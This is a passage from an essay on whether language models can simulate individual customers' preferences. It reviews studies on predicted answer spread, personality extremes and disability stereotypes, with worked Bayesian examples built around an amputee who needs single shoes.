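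Restoring the lost variety doesn't by itself make a model better at predicting which person has which preference. In one of the datasets, training GPT-4.1 further on human answers widened the spread of its predictions from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread, but the person-specific variation it recovered fell by more than half. Similarly, if one customer in a hundred at a shop wants single shoes, a simulation could assign that wish to one customer at random. The simulation would have exactly the right variety, but it would pick the right customer only one time in a hundred.

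Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, obtained much better results in Germany. They drew 500 people from a long-running household survey, gave three open models up to 766 of each person's answers, and had them predict 183 others. The best correlation was 0.59. On average, the spread of the models' answers was 99 percent of the human spread for Qwen 3, 88 percent for Gemma 4 and 107 percent for Ministral 3, so language models don't always make people seem too similar. Extra information about a person raised accuracy by 8.6 points on questions that the model had answered badly without it, and by 2.2 points on the easiest questions.

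The questions probably explain much of the difference. About two thirds of the answers the twins had to predict concerned work, income, housing or migration, and under 4 percent concerned attitudes, values or personality. Someone's answers about their home may make another answer about it easy to predict, but their taste in music is much less useful for predicting their taste in food.

People with extreme personality traits seem particularly hard to model. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had GPT-4 and three open models read people's Facebook posts and complete a 60-question personality test for them. The models did better for people with scores near the middle of each trait. For people with very high or low scores, the predictions often stayed near the centre, or were good at one end of the scale and poor at the other. GPT-4 was better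 at portraying unusual people than at recognising them from their posts. When it received someone's actual trait scores instead, it could often express them consistently in its answers, especially for extraversion and neuroticism.

Choice experiments are closer to shopping. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) compares people's choices with those of simulated participants in surveys like the immigration one that Bayley and colleagues used. The match was fairly strong overall but weak for individuals, and for some subgroups the simulated preferences were negatively correlated with the real ones. All of these tests concern answers to single questions or the weights of single attributes, not how the value of one item depends on another.

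### Guessing from a stated identity

A system may know one fact about a customer, such as a disability, and infer preferences from it. To test whether models do this the way members of a group would, Wang and colleagues collected answers from people in each group and from outsiders imitating a member, then measured which answers the model's resembled more.

For people with impaired vision, the models often sounded like outsiders imitating them. This happened in 18 of 24 comparisons, across four models and six measures, on a question about what life is like for them in America, and in 27 of 48 on political questions. One model's answer about immigration, written in this role, began with regret that it might not be able to see the border or read statistics. Many blind people read statistics with screen readers or braille, and the study's category also included people who are colour-blind. The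 researchers suggest that text mentioning a group often comes from outsiders, so a model learns what others think about its members. They do not report a consistent effect for the other disability category, people with ADD or ADHD.

The study used 2023 models. It argues that newer models will have the same problem because of how developers train them, but the experiment could not test this.

An accurate stereotype can also mislead. A model told that Reid is an amputee might predict that she wants single shoes. That is right for running shoes, but she wears two shoes with her everyday prosthesis, so she wants everyday shoes in pairs, as most people do.

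Her disability is still a good reason to ask. Suppose that 30 percent of amputees want a single shoe of a certain kind, compared with 0.1 percent of all customers. The expected information from asking then rises from 0.004 bits to 0.62, so a system that picks informative questions would no longer skip this one. If the customer says yes, the probability that she wants only pairs falls from 70 to 11 percent. If she says no, it rises to 98 percent. The system would then use her disability to decide whether to ask, and rely mainly on her answer to infer what she wants.

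Reviewers may miss a bad inference. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), participants sometimes accepted familiar stereotypes while questioning unfamiliar ones. A shop can avoid having to infer who needs a single shoe by selling single shoes to anyone, as Zappos did. Amplitude says one benefit is that customers don't have to explain themselves at the till.

### In defence of the average

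Language models are not the only method that makes unusual people look more ordinary. Statistical models fitted to survey answers, like those that Arcanjo and colleagues used for comparison, do so on purpose. In a simple version, the estimate of what a person would pay after n answers is

w × (average of the person's answers) + (1 − w) × (population average),

where

w = nS² / (nS² + N²).

S measures how much people differ, and N measures the noise in a single answer. Suppose people would pay $40 for something on average, S and N are equal, and a customer says $100. Her answer gets half the weight, so the estimate is $70. That is too low if she really would pay $100. Across all customers, though, this rule makes smaller errors than taking every answer at face value, because extreme answers are more likely to contain large mistakes.

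The rule works well only if S is right. In three of the four datasets that Ahn and colleagues studied, the spread of language models' answers was typically 49 to 63 percent of the human spread. If a system took S from simulated people with 60 percent of the real spread, the customer's answer would get 26 percent of the weight and the estimate would be $56. She would have to answer about three times to have the influence that one answer should have had. A model fitted to real answers can instead estimate S from the data, but there is no data to use if the shop has never offered single shoes.

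Defaults based on typical preferences also save most people effort. A shop that made every customer add the left and right shoes to the cart separately would annoy nearly all of them. The shop can sell shoes in pairs by default and still serve customers who want only one, because a link to single shoes on the same page would barely inconvenience the rest.

The best argument for language models is that they may contain information about needs that don't appear in sales data. WGBH described a shoe exchange used by the mother of a boy with uneven feet, and the BBC described a Facebook group where amputees swap or donate spare shoes. Amplitude mentions people whose shoes wear unevenly. Writing of this kind could lead a model to suggest customers like Reid and Pimblett even when no such customers appear in the sales records. The tests of simulated people had models predict answers, not list exceptions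 to a rule, so they provide little evidence about how well models would list exceptions. Such a list could be useful even if the model's probabilities were poor, because a possibility that starts at 0.1 percent needs only three purchases to become the more likely explanation, but no number of purchases can make up for leaving it off the list.

### Wrong guesses and missing offers

Reid's situation depends far more on what the shop sells than on how confident its system is.

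| System's prior for "pairs only" | Shop also sells single shoes | Shop sells only pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Corrected after one purchase | Never corrected |
| 99.9% | Corrected after three purchases | Never corrected |
| 100% | Never corrected, but she can still buy one shoe | Never corrected |

When shops sell single shoes, a language model with a bad prior gives a woman who needs only one shoe some unhelpful recommendations. But even a perfect prior would not get her a single shoe if shops sold only pairs. They did so for decades before language models existed, because selling one shoe at half price leaves the shop with another that only someone who needs a shoe for the other foot will buy.

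The prior does more harm when a program acts before the person can. A bidding proxy that treats shoes as always coming in pairs could spend £200 of Reid's money on a pair. A survey of simulated customers is worse in one respect, because the people it misrepresents may never learn of it and so never object. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* gives the example of a city whose simulation shows conservative residents all preferring paper forms, which could lead planners to cut back digital services for them. In both cases the error comes from the prior, and checking with the people concerned would correct it.

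A plain statement can correct a wrong prior faster than purchases can. Suppose half of one-footed customers would at some point write to a shop that they have one foot and need one shoe, while one typical customer in 10,000 would write this by mistake or as a joke. A single message then divides the odds of "pairs only" by 5,000, which lowers its probability from 99.9 percent to 17 percent. Language models are good at reading such messages, and a system built on one could act on them at once if the shop sold single shoes.

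Reid sent Nike almost exactly this message. In *Diversity and Inclusion*, she reproduces her question, in which she asked for one shoe "because I only have one foot". According to the BBC, the company offered her a one-time 15 percent discount.
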